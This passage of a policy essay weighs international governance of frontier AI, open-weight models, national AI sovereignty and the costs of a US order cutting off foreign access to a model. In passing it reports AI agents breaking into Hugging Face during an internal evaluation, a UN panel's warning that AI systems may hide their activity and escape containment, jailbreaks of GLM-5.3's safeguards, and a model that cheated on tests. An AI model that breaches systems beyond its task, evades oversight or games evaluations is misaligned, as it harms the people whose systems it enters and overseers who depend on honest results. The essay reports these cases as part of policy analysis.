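When the rules should apply is also unclear. The leaders want testing before deployment, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during an internal evaluation, and one of the models involved was unreleased, according to The Decoder. A threshold that applied only at release would come too late for that kind of accident. For an open-weight model, notice after release would be almost useless. States would also have to decide whether the rules cover models built for their armed forces.

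The call also does not mention consultation when a government withdraws access. Under its terms, the United States could have told other states about Fable 5's abilities on 9 June and still cut off their citizens' access three days later without consulting them.

### What the United Nations has set up

UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the call the day it launched and urged member states to explore creating the institution, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). A few days earlier, he had said the world could not afford "a race to the bottom on AI safety", as Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) reports. The UN already has two AI bodies, but neither can set rules.

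The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 to report each year on the technology's opportunities, risks and effects outside the military field. The panel published its first brief, on the loss of human control, on the day the leaders launched their call. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said that control can fail when an AI system's goals don't match what people want, it can pursue those goals, and its surroundings let it do so. *غوتيريش يرحب بإطلاق مبادرة دولية لضبط نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي*, from the Emirati news agency WAM, summarises the brief in Arabic. The panel warned that containment cannot guarantee control as systems get better at finding weaknesses and hiding their activity. Practices from aviation and medicine, such as incident reports and independent audits, may also not be enough.

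The panel could help with the disagreement about numbers, because governments that accept the same evidence are more likely to agree on what a safeguard is worth. However, much of the best evidence belongs to companies. Guterres encouraged experts from the frontier laboratories to engage with the panel, but he cannot compel them to.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the political counterpart of the panel and lets every country take part in the discussion. Its next session is due in New York in May 2027. Governments can discuss the panel's findings there, but the states themselves would have to make any binding rules.

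The Security Council has more power because it can bind every UN member, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto its decisions. France called a council meeting on AI for 23 September. ChannelNews reports that French Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot asked for global governance of AI under the UN, with the companies taking part. Amodei proposed that states begin with narrow agreements that every member could support, such as a ban on using AI to design biological weapons. He also asked for evaluation and verification that could keep pace with the technology, common tests for loss of control and misuse, and a system for reporting serious incidents.

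In June Amodei had urged democracies to form a coalition without China and trade chips within it. The two plans are compatible if the universal rules stay narrow and the coalition keeps control of access to models and chips. A ban on AI-designed biological weapons is a sensible place to start, because most states have already renounced such weapons and would give up very little. The Security Council also set a precedent in 2004, when it required all states to pass laws to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other non-state groups, without waiting for each state to ratify a treaty. Limits on the general capabilities of frontier models would require the permanent members to give up much more, so they would be more likely to veto them.

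At the close of an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres asked states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that the framework would require common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of evaluating and verifying risks. He also wanted AI companies to be accountable as makers of aircraft and medicines are, Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports.

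In September 2025, more than 200 people, including 10 Nobel laureates, called for international "red lines" on AI by the end of 2026, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*. That left very little time to reach an agreement, and with weeks to go, none looks close.

### China's proposed world organisation

China proposed its own global body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, in July 2025 and hoped to base it in Shanghai. Announcing the proposal, Premier Li Qiang warned that a few countries and companies could end up monopolising AI, and offered to share Chinese technology, particularly with developing countries. President Xi Jinping promoted the plan to Asia-Pacific leaders that November.

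Li emphasised development more than the 22 leaders later did, which appeals to governments that worry more about going without AI than about losing control of it. The Chinese plan also gives them an alternative to Washington's trusted-partner schemes. But the United States is unlikely to accept standards from a Chinese-sponsored body that meets in Shanghai, and an American-led coalition has much the same weakness. If two organisations set different tests, developers could choose the easier one.

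Xi presented AI as a public good for the whole world. China's open-weight models are closer to being a public good in the economists' sense than America's hosted ones. But under Beijing's draft export controls, other countries would get the most advanced weights only if the Chinese government allowed it.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty as a model

Støre compared the institution he wanted to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that some experts also favour something like nuclear arms control for AI, with verified limits on both sides. The nuclear agreement most relevant to poorer countries is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in 1968.

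Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and let the IAEA check their nuclear material. In return, the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits other parties to help them develop it where they can. The five recognised nuclear powers, which had all tested a weapon before 1967, also promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

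The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been fairly successful. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 or 20 countries, or more, might have nuclear weapons within about a decade, but today nine do. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Many states without nuclear weapons complain that the nuclear powers have not kept their disarmament commitments.

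Poorer states could ask for a similar trade over AI, accepting common safety rules and incident reporting in return for access to rich states' models, computing power and expertise. The September call goes some way towards this, since the leaders want stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". Participants at the Barbados summit went further and proposed regional pools of AI processors, to give each country a basic level of computing power. In the ten-state example, the large state could offer the small ones this kind of help in return for adopting the safeguard.

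But poorer states have less to offer than their counterparts did in 1968. Many countries could eventually have built a nuclear bomb, so their promise not to was valuable, whereas few could build a frontier model soon. Their cooperation is still worth something, because criminals can run open-weight models anywhere and a company could move its data centres to a country with weak rules. But that cooperation may be worth less than the access these states want.

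Peaceful and military uses are easier to separate in nuclear technology than in AI. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to about 5% or less, while weapons typically use about 90%, and inspectors can measure the difference. Even so, India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. An inspector examining a dual-use AI model could not tell peaceful access from military access. Model weights are also easier to copy than nuclear material is to make.

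The biggest difference is that the main danger from frontier AI may come from the countries that are already ahead, as the breach of Hugging Face by an American company's agents suggests. The treaty was mainly meant to stop more states from getting nuclear weapons, and it left five states armed. An AI treaty that restrained Kenya and Kazakhstan but not developers in California and Beijing would miss most of the risk. An AI agreement would therefore need to limit the leading states from the start, whereas the nuclear powers only promised to negotiate about their own arsenals.

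Poorer states would also need to know that the access they received in return would last. A country that relies on a hosted model could lose it within hours if it quarrelled with the supplier, whereas a country that had bought a reactor would still have it, though it might have trouble getting fuel. Regional processor pools running open-weight models would be safer for the recipients, but the rich states could not then withdraw the models from a country that broke the rules.

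## The case for open access and national self-reliance

Nobody can take back a model once its weights are public. That makes open-weight models hard to regulate by treaty, but it is also their main attraction for people who hold the fourth position. They make two arguments. The first is that everyone is safer when frontier models are widely available, because more people can look for flaws and no single government can cut off access. The second is that a country should own or control the models it depends on, whether or not others have them too.

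Open access and national self-reliance can conflict. A French model that only French institutions could use would make France more self-reliant without giving anyone else access. A Norwegian hospital that runs a Chinese open-weight model benefits from open access, but Norway has no say over the company that will build the next version.

### How wide access could protect

Tang Jie, a professor at Tsinghua University, founded the Chinese developer Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. On 11 July 2026, four days after Reuters reported that Beijing might limit foreign access to Chinese models, he sent his staff a letter defending openness. He argued that real security comes from many people building, sharing and supervising a technology in the open, not from closing it off. Z.ai had released its GLM-5.2 model under the MIT licence, which lets anyone download it, run it and use it commercially.

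Tang does not explain how sharing would stop an attack, but one plausible way is by helping organizations find flaws in their own software. When a program is as widely used as OpenBSD, one good team can find a flaw on behalf of all its users, so a closed scheme like Project Glasswing may be enough. But much other software runs in only one place. Nobody outside a water company is likely to check the program that controls its pumps, and the company may not be allowed to send the code abroad. With an open-weight model, the company can search for flaws on its own machines.

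Attackers can use the same model. Fixing flaws may also be the slower step, since nearly all of those that Mythos Preview had found by April were still unrepaired. Another thousand people searching might mostly add to the backlog. Wide access probably helps most when whoever finds a flaw can also fix it, and least with old equipment that nobody maintains.

The case for public oversight is stronger. Anyone can test open weights without the developer's permission, whereas in the dispute over Fable 5 outsiders mostly had to rely on what Anthropic and the government told them. But the weights are just numbers, and reading them does not show what a model will do. Tang seems to accept this, because he plans to spend on the order of ten billion yuan to work out how a model's internal calculations lead to its decisions.

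Andrew Ng, who used to lead the Google Brain research team, makes a different case for openness. *Open platforms beat power plays*, which he wrote in June, focuses on who controls access and says little about finding flaws. He points out that Anthropic had restricted Fable 5 before the government did, by barring developers from using the model to build competing language models. At first Anthropic also secretly weakened the model's answers for users it detected doing such research, and it began telling them only after a backlash. Ng therefore thinks developers' power over access is a problem too, and an agreement between governments would not solve it.

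Ng's argument depends heavily on his belief that Anthropic hasn't built "anything like a bomb". The PHP flaws that researchers found with AI in October are a reason to be more worried than he is.

Other Western defenders of open weights have tried to measure the danger. In 2024 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed judging a release by its marginal risk, the additional harm it makes possible compared with closed models, search engines and other existing tools. That July the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, recommended monitoring open-weight models without restricting them, because it found too little evidence to justify limits.

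Anthropic reasoned in much the same way when it compared the Fable 5 jailbreak with what other models could do. By this test, publishing a model no stronger than existing open ones adds little risk, while publishing the first open model able to finish the UK institute's 32-step attack would add much more.

### When a published model turns out to be dangerous

Anthropic could respond to the jailbreak by training a new classifier and applying it to every user's requests. Z.ai could publish a corrected version of GLM-5.2, but attackers would keep the old one. They could also run it without a separate program to screen requests, and train it further to remove its tendency to refuse.

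Tang says Z.ai will train human ethics, social norms and national law into the model's values rather than add safeguards afterwards. This might make those values harder to remove, but developers have yet to show that such training can stop a skilled person with the weights from doing so.

A more cautious defender of openness could accept a delay. The developer would first offer a model only through its own servers, while testers studied it and software maintainers fixed the flaws it could find. It would publish the weights once similar abilities were common. This would keep most of the benefits of open access, but testers might still miss an ability that somebody discovers after the weights are published, when the model can no longer be withdrawn.

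In his letter, Tang sets no level of ability at which Z.ai would withhold its weights, though he treats safety as a condition for society to allow such technology at all. Li (2026), in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI, but Z.ai founder warns of limits*, reports that Tang also sees new risks to human oversight in AI systems that improve their own development. Z.ai is working towards such systems, so it may need a threshold soon.

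Tang has other interests besides safety. According to Gordon (2026) in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, Z.ai's shares rose over 30% on the first trading day after Anthropic's shutdown. Business Standard's *Zhipu founder backs open-source AI as global security debate intensifies* notes that Tang started the company with state backing and believes AI should serve national strategy.

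### What the June order changed for other countries

The second argument rests on what happened in June, not on a theory about how openness affects security. Foreign organisations lost access to a model they had just begun to build on, and their own governments could do nothing about it. Even the British government, which lobbied for an exemption, was told there was "zero chance" of getting one, according to *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026).

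The European Commission called the order a further reason to strengthen Europe's technological sovereignty. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that European researchers agreed the order was a warning but disagreed about what to do. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wanted Europe to develop and run its own capable models. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for an "Airbus moment", with countries investing together in models, chips and energy-efficient computing. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete with models like Mythos and should instead secure access through contracts tied to data-centre investment and backed by credible trade threats.

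A contract with a developer would not have been enough to guarantee access in June. Legion LegalTech said it had one and still lost access. Röttger's plan would also need a promise from Washington and something to bargain with. Baroness Lloyd, answering for the British government in the House of Lords, described its aim as building technologies "that no one else can do without", according to Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*. Self-reliance in this sense means having enough leverage to make others hesitate to cut Britain off.

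Indian commentators had a similar debate. In *The fable lesson* (2026), Yadav argues that India lacks the computing power and chip industry for a frontier model and should use its huge market as leverage. Sridhar Vembu, chief scientist of the software company Zoho, urged Indian organisations to adopt smaller Indian and Chinese open models rather than "pay money to people who don't even want to sell to you" (Telegraph India, *AI curbs expose domestic gaps as India Inc seeks stronger sovereign strategy*).

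### Chips, power, money and talent

Tang writes that leading foreign companies are planning clusters of one or two million AI chips. India's national programme had raised the country's supply of AI chips from about 10,000 to about 40,000 by August, according to Mint's *India's quest for sovereign AI is off to a splendid start*. Even if India used all 40,000 to train one model, a planned foreign cluster would be 25 to 50 times larger.

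A chip of this kind uses over a kilowatt once cooling and networking are included, so a million of them need more than a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen told The Decoder that Germany's power generation has fallen to its 1985 level. France is better placed because it has plenty of low-carbon electricity.

China shows that electricity alone is not enough. Yao Shunyu, a Tencent researcher formerly of OpenAI, said in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) that China was strong in power and infrastructure, but that its main bottlenecks were the machines that print advanced chips and the software that runs on those chips. He also thought that China had many excellent researchers but too few willing to take big risks. He said Chinese teams can usually reproduce a method within months once someone else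 has proved that it works. A country content to follow the frontier can therefore manage with fewer original ideas, but it still needs the chips.

Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte of memory. Eight recent AI chips with 192 gigabytes each can hold it and still have memory left for the computation. A ministry could run such a model on one large server, though serving a whole country's offices and hospitals would take many more.

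| | National frontier model | Shared regional model | Open-weight model run at home |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What a country must supply | The chips, power, money and staff of a leading developer | A share of these, and agreement with its partners on who decides | Chips to run the model, and staff to test and adapt it |
| What foreigners could still withhold | New chips | New chips, or a partner's cooperation | New chips and the next version of the model |
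| Main weakness | Very high cost, with no guarantee of keeping up | Slow joint decisions | It trails the best closed models, and attackers can have it too |

The Airbus comparison shows both the promise and the difficulty of the regional option. European governments founded the aircraft maker in 1970 and supported it with loans, and in 2003 it delivered more airliners than Boeing for the first time. But an airliner can sell for decades, while a frontier model may have a serious competitor within months. A slow consortium could spend its money on a model that is out of date by the time it is released.

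### What Britain and India are paying for

The British government's autumn 2026 Budget included more than £700 million for AI, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026). Over £415 million of this is for security, including £120 million for the AI Security Institute. Another £140 million goes to Sovereign AI, the state body that backs British AI companies, and to related work. TechUK, which represents the technology industry, calls that modest by global standards.

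The UK Sovereign AI Fund has £500 million to invest and offers up to a million hours of processor time, enough to run 1,000 processors for about six weeks. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million processor hours for the final training run of its V3 model in 2024. The British offer could help a start-up build a specialised model, but it is far too small to train a frontier model.

The results so far match those limits. In November, the fund joined a financing round of more than £500 million for Fractile, which designs AI chips, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm*. On 2 December, the government awarded the first two contracts in a separate £180 million procurement programme, neither of them for a British rival to Claude. Arondite will help the armed forces run AI across their systems, and Doubleword will work on making the state's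 computing cheaper, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*.

This independence is only partial. Under the same Budget, a new initiative to protect Britain from biological threats will get up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic. In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), AI minister Kanishka Narayan said that Britain "cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas", which still allows for some reliance on it.

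India is putting more of its money into models. The IndiaAI Mission has a budget of about 104 billion rupees, or a little over $1 billion. Business Today's *India accelerates AI development by backing 12 AI projects* lists grants and computing support totaling about 22 billion rupees for 12 projects. Nearly half goes to BharatGen, a group led by IIT Bombay that is building open-weight models for Indian languages. Sarvam AI, a start-up, gets about 2.5 billion rupees in computing support and has raised $234 million from investors.

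The mission's entire budget is small compared with a leading AI developer's revenue. The Chinese outlet 36Kr puts Anthropic's annualized revenue in June at more than $47 billion. At that rate, Anthropic takes in the equivalent of the mission's budget in about nine days. T.V. Mohandas Pai, a former finance chief of Infosys, wants India to spend 500 billion rupees a year on AI and other advanced technology. Mint's commentary sets a cheaper goal, under which India doesn't need its own equivalent of Claude as long as the tools its government relies on run on Indian soil and no foreign order can disable them.

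### How widely people use Chinese open-weight models

For many countries, the cheapest route to self-reliance is a Chinese model, and many developers already use one. Gordon reports that in the week of the shutdown, the four most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, came from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Tencent and Xiaomi. The shutdown order can't explain much of this ranking, because most of that week came before Anthropic switched off Fable 5. Price is a better explanation, since DeepSeek charged $3.48 per million output tokens (short pieces of text) for its V4 Pro model, about a fourteenth of Anthropic's price for Fable 5.

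OpenRouter's figures leave out customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic and anyone who runs a model on their own machines. Downloads are a closer measure of the second group. A 2025 study by Shayne Longpre and colleagues of download records from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, found that Chinese developers had about 17% of recent downloads and American companies about 16%. However, a user may download a model many times, or download it and never use it.

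Using a Chinese model doesn't by itself make anyone self-reliant. A company that uses DeepSeek through OpenRouter is renting a hosted model, and its supplier can cut it off. The company gains independence only if it keeps a copy of the weights and has somewhere to run them.

Francesca Musiani of the French research centre CNRS said that most European companies put performance and productivity ahead of full sovereignty, according to Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*. Keeping an open-weight model ready as a backup would be a much smaller sacrifice for them than giving up the best American models, and could keep essential services running during another shutdown.

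### Foreign chips and the next release

A country that runs its own copy of a model usually does so on American-designed chips. The US government could block further sales, but the installed chips would keep working. An embargo would therefore hurt gradually, as machines wore out and demand grew, and the country would have time to find another supplier or make do with smaller models.

Chinese chips are one alternative. Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 entirely on Huawei processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts*. If so, China has partly solved its own reliance on foreign chips. India or Germany would still be buying foreign chips, from a country whose government has its own reasons to restrict exports.

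Chinese models also reflect their makers' choices. OhmyNews' *즈푸 CEO의 긴급 서한, 무슨 내용이 담겼나* points out that Tang's plan to write national law into a model's values matters to foreigners, because anyone who downloads the model gets those values too. A government that adopts a foreign model should test how it answers politically sensitive questions and whether it writes less secure code for some users than for others.

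The supply of new versions may be the harder problem. An old model still works, but it becomes less useful for defence as attackers get better ones. China's draft export rules could let Beijing withhold the weights of the country's strongest models, and a company can stop publishing weights for commercial reasons at any time. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen told The Decoder that nobody should count on companies to keep releasing open-weight models, and that Europe needs several providers of its own. That would be much safer than relying on Z.ai or DeepSeek, but Europe would then have to find the chips, power and money to develop its own models.

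## What limits on foreign users achieve and what they cost

Governments limit foreign users mainly to keep dangerous abilities from rivals. A limit works only until the rival gets the same ability some other way. By late 2026 several organisations had estimated how long that takes, and most of their figures fall between four and seven months. The June order kept Fable 5 offline for 18 days.

### How rivals get around a limit

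A rival that can't openly use a hosted model has several other options:

- It can hide who its users are or where they are.
- It can go through an intermediary, such as a reseller or a subsidiary in another country.
- It can steal the weights, by breaking into the developer's computers or with an employee's help.
- It can collect the model's answers and train its own model on them (distillation).
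- It can build an equally good model, or download one that somebody else has published.

Nationality checks work best on users who answer truthfully, as a Norwegian hospital would and an intelligence service would not. Anthropic closed the first two routes and interrupted distillation by switching its models off for everyone, but this also cut off Americans. The shutdown did not protect against theft or against a rival's own model.

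Unauthorised parties can gain access to a model even when only a few customers are approved to use it. Matthew Ferren, a former Pentagon strategist, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* that this had reportedly happened with restricted models before the June order. He gives it as one of two reasons why the White House abruptly changed course.

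Distillation can happen on a huge scale despite limits on foreign users. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that publishes on AI risk, reports Anthropic's claim that Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months, or about 1.7 million a day, even though Anthropic does not offer Claude in China.

The same podcast episode cites an estimate that, based on computing power alone, Chinese models would be about 13 months behind American ones. The actual lag is about half that, and the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimates that distillation closes roughly half the gap. If Chinese developers couldn't copy American models, they would probably find other ways to catch up, so ending distillation might add less than six months to the American lead. 80,000 Hours is also arguing a position, since the episode uses these numbers to claim that the United States has room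 to slow down.

Distillation may copy some abilities better than others. The Decoder suggests this could be why Moonshot's Kimi K3 is so much worse than American models at writing exploits. American developers' filters block many of the answers that would teach this skill, which could make it harder to copy than ordinary programming.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Restricting foreign access to a model is useful only until an equally good open-weight model is available, because rivals can then download that one instead. The restriction may stop being useful sooner against a rival that has a good unpublished model of its own.

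The research group Epoch AI measures the lag with an index that combines many tests of general ability. Government testers have looked specifically at hacking, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Epoch published its own cyber estimate in October, in Lee and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

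| Measurement | Open models | How far behind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best open models since January | 4 months on average, in general ability |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months in general ability, 4 on cyber |
| AISI, summer 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months on cyber |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months on cyber |

For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored 153.5, so Kimi was at least five months behind, a slightly longer lag than the average for leading open models.

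Epoch also gives the average gap as 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The four-month figure may therefore understate the gap. The scores are also uncertain, and the range for Kimi K2.6, 148 to 159, includes GPT-5.5's score of 158. An index of general ability also doesn't measure how far behind a model is at any one dangerous skill.

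AISI's figures are more useful for that. The institute gave the models five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best models from February. On the 32-step simulated attack, which requires much longer planning, it got only about as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November. That result accounts for the upper figure of seven months.

The headline range understates how far behind DeepSeek is. Its model was five months behind on the short tasks, but in the long simulation it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best models at hacking even when it was new. AISI treats the simulations as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. A model can also get stuck in a simulation because it loses track of a long plan, even if it has the hacking skills for the next step.

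It is unclear whether the gap is shrinking. AISI's figures suggest that open models are catching up, since it had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an estimate of about three months for general ability in October 2025, slightly less than the four months it found the following May. Epoch's cyber index may differ from AISI's results because it draws on about fifteen tests that Epoch says mostly measure how well a model builds exploits, while AISI uses a broader mix of tasks.

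The gap between open models and the frontier can look much larger on one test than on another. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 91% and Mythos Preview at 93%. On a private test that asked models to rewrite programs in another programming language, the scores were 42% and 80%. Developers can train for public tests, sometimes without meaning to, so results on them probably make open models look closer to the frontier than they are.

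These lags also show only how old the closed models were when open ones matched them. Today's best closed model may stay ahead for a longer or shorter time. When GLM-5.2 caught up with February's closed models, Mythos Preview was already two months old and much stronger than they were. AISI warns that its results do not predict how quickly open models will match an improvement of that size.

In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had completed a 32-step attack in one of ten attempts. Moonshot was due to publish the model's weights by 27 July, less than four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. But Kimi K3 averaged only 17 steps, compared with 22 for Mythos Preview in April and 28.5 for the best American models by July. The testers also asked models to write exploits for 41 real flaws in part of Chrome. Kimi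 K3 never produced the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code, while the best American models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August, came closer. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), concludes that the model can build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview can. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts on the same Chrome flaws, and Mythos Preview in 56. By that test, an open model took four to five months to catch up.

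Epoch's cyber index puts GLM-5.3 further behind. A lag of six or seven months in August would match it to models from January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. Anthropic also has an interest in the closer comparison, because it sells closed models and had restricted Mythos Preview on the grounds that others would soon have the same skill.

The security company Irregular independently tested GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios, each with several stages that depended on earlier ones. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). In another test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked the model to find them. Code that the model remembered from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs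 that Irregular examined, so the result is a poor guide to how well GLM-5.3 would do with unfamiliar software. Irregular had seen closed models use remembered code too, so this may not change the gap between GLM-5.3 and closed models much.

A somewhat weaker model that rarely refuses may be more useful to an attacker than a stronger one that often refuses. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards with simple techniques in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, and report that the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards on. Open models are also cheap. AISI estimates that one long simulated attack costs about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's model, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. Repeated attempts don't help, though, if the model always gets stuck at the same step.

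### How much time a limit buys

Withholding a hosted model can delay a rival until the limit ends or an equal model becomes available. If an equal model takes four to seven months to appear, or roughly 120 to 210 days, the June order's 18 days covered between 9% and 15% of that time.

Even this probably overstates the delay, because foreigners could use Fable 5 for three days before the order and again after Lutnick withdrew it. Other models may also have already been able to write the disputed exploit code.

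A delay of several months would be more useful, particularly for repairing known flaws. Most cyberattacks target flaws that companies haven't yet patched even though a fix exists, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Technical staff often have to check that a fix won't crash their systems, and many fixes require taking a system offline for a while. In tests on published Windows fixes, Mythos built each of its exploits in less than six hours.

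Suppose a hospital needs 30 days to install a software fix. If an attacker needs three weeks of expert work to turn that fix into an exploit, the hospital is exposed for nine days. A model that does the work in six hours would extend that to almost the whole month. Keeping such a model from attackers for five months would reduce the danger from every fix published in that time. The hospital could also use those months to speed up its updates, and faster updates would keep helping after the delay ended.

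Even installing updates immediately can't protect some users, because developers of open-source software often publish a fix in the program's code before they release the update. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes in Firefox into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Software projects can respond by shortening the time between publishing a fix and releasing the update, or by keeping security fixes private until the update is ready. A few months' warning would be enough for many projects to do this, but by October anyone could already download the model.

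A delay helps only if defenders can use the time better than attackers can. Project Glasswing was designed to give selected defenders that advantage, but the June shutdown took Mythos 5 away from both sides. If neither side can use a model for 18 days, the main effect is to postpone the contest between them by 18 days. The loss to Glasswing partners may have been modest, because Anthropic's other models stayed online and the partners probably still had Mythos Preview.

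### Defenders who lost access

The order made no exception for foreigners whose work protected Americans. Volunteers around the world maintain open-source programs that American banks and government agencies rely on. If a maintainer in Germany can't use the best model to look for flaws, those banks may stay exposed to them.

Ferren argues for giving these tools to as many defenders as possible, even if some attackers get them too. This argument is strongest where defenders can act on what they find. Henry Papadatos, an AI-safety researcher, points out in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. He was arguing against publishing dangerous models, but slow defenders are also hurt most by losing months they could spend on repairs.

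Defenders can use open models as substitutes. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in that July. As open models improve, a ban on foreign users harms defenders less and holds rivals back less, because both can use those models instead. But open models help some defenders much more than others. Hugging Face employs people who run large models, whereas a small water company would need to buy a finished product.

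Harm to foreign defenders during the 18 days is plausible, but nobody seems to have published an estimate of it. An estimate would be hard to make because there is no record of flaws that nobody looked for.

### Foreign staff at American laboratories

Rasser (2026) points out in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the order also shut out Anthropic's own foreign employees. They had to wait two weeks before they could use even Mythos 5 again.

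American AI research depends heavily on people from abroad. Of the leading AI researchers working at American institutions in 2022, 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States, according to the think tank MacroPolo. The order mainly affected people on temporary visas, since many researchers from abroad have become citizens or permanent residents. Those on temporary visas include recent recruits, who may find it easiest to take a job elsewhere.

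There appear to be no figures on whether people turned down jobs or left because of the order. The closest measured precedent is the China Initiative, a US Justice Department programme against economic espionage that investigated many scientists of Chinese origin between 2018 and 2022. Yu Xie and colleagues estimated in 2023 that departures of Chinese-born scientists from the United States rose by about 75% after the programme began. The pandemic and better jobs in China probably contributed to the rise, and the threat of prosecution is much more frightening than losing access to a model for two weeks. The study still gives some reason to expect that a lasting rule based on nationality would drive people away.

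### Customers' and allies' trust

Most of the evidence about lost trust is what people said that summer. Mark Carney reportedly warned other G7 leaders that the ban showed the danger of relying on American models. Ferren wrote that the restrictions had caused widespread uncertainty in the cybersecurity market, and that allies wouldn't adopt American models if Washington kept restricting access without warning. The Council on Foreign Relations published his article on 22 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, so he could only predict what customers would do.

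The available numbers don't show much about how customers responded to the shutdown. Z.ai's share price jumped afterward, but that reflects what investors expected, not necessarily what customers did. There seem to be no published counts of cancelled contracts, or of foreign customers who switched to another model in June and stayed with it after Fable 5 came back. Anthropic and the cloud companies that sell its models could count these, but they have little reason to publish bad figures.

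People have predicted a similar loss of trust before. After Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US surveillance in 2013, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, estimated that US cloud companies could lose $22 billion to $35 billion in revenue over three years. European governments talked a great deal about digital sovereignty, but customers who complained about American companies often kept buying from them. European providers' share of their own cloud market fell by about half between 2017 and 2022, according to the market analysts Synergy Research.

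Foreign customers might react more strongly to a shutdown than they did to surveillance. Moving a company's data out of a cloud service can take years, while a programmer can often replace one AI model with another in a few days. A shutdown also stops people's work immediately, which surveillance doesn't. Perhaps customers would most likely keep the American model and arrange a backup. That would hardly affect Anthropic's revenue, but it would make the next American threat to cut off access less persuasive.

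### The encryption controls of the 1990s

The United States has tried before to keep a software capability from foreigners. Until 1996, it treated strong encryption as a munition. Encryption scrambles data with a secret key, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. American companies could generally export only products with keys of 40 bits or less, so Netscape made one browser with 128-bit keys for Americans and a weaker one for everyone else.

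A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values (2⁴⁰). In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French student, took eight days to find one of the export version's keys, using spare time on about 120 computers. A bank with foreign customers could not rely on keys this weak.

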